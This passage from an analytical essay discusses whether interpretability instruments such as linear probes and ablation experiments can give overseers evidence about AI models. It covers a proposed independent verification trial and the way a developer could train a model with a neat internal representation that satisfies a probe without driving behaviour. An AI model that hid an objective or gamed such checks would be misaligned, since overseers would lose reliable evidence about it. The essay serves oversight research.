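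This argument shows why overseers need evidence from inside the model, but it doesn't show that today's instruments can supply enough of it. Nanda instead suggests combining many imperfect checks. An instrument can improve the combination even if it is less accurate than the other checks, as long as it makes different mistakes. He also sees value in using instruments to suggest explanations for strange behaviour, which people can then test by other means. In the Opus 4.6 audit, for example, a partly false description led researchers to faulty training data. Researchers have no comparable way to confirm that a model has no hidden objective, because there is no equivalent data to look for.

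Seth and Sankarapu think laws and official guidelines already require more than anyone can verify. They reviewed 21 governance documents, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and found that many require evidence about properties such as hidden objectives or the potential for loss of control. The AI Act, for example, requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but doesn't specify how accurate an interpretation must be. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that behavioural tests can't support claims that such properties are absent, and that interpretability isn't mature enough to support them by itself.

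They propose a voluntary trial in which a developer makes a specific claim about a model, such as that it reliably refuses to help with biological weapons. The developer supplies three kinds of evidence from the model's internals:

- a linear probe that predicts from activations whether a prompt calls for the behaviour, with an AUROC of at least 0.95;
- an experiment showing that disabling certain components makes the model refuse much less often;
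- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the responsible components emerged during safety training.

An independent verifier reproduces the results on secure hardware that keeps the model's weights secret, and publishes the outcome even if the attempt fails. The verifier or another independent body sets the minimum thresholds in advance. Like a test on planted cases, these rules stop a developer from choosing the threshold afterwards or hiding a failure.

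However, the trial would not test the claims that motivate it. Seth and Sankarapu require that a verifier be able to decide, for each test example, whether the property holds. Refusing to help with weapons meets this condition, but ordinary behavioural tests already provide useful evidence about it. The condition excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objective. The AUROC threshold is also less demanding than it sounds, because a probe can exceed it and still miss most bad cases when false alarms have to be rare.

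Seth and Sankarapu take seriously the objection that this evidence might be as fragile as the evidence it is supposed to improve. A developer could even train a model to have a neat internal representation that satisfies the probe but plays no part in the model's behaviour. They answer that three kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one, though the developer prepares all three from the same model. If others can't reproduce the trial's results, they think governments should ask developers to prove less rather than accept weaker evidence for the same claims.
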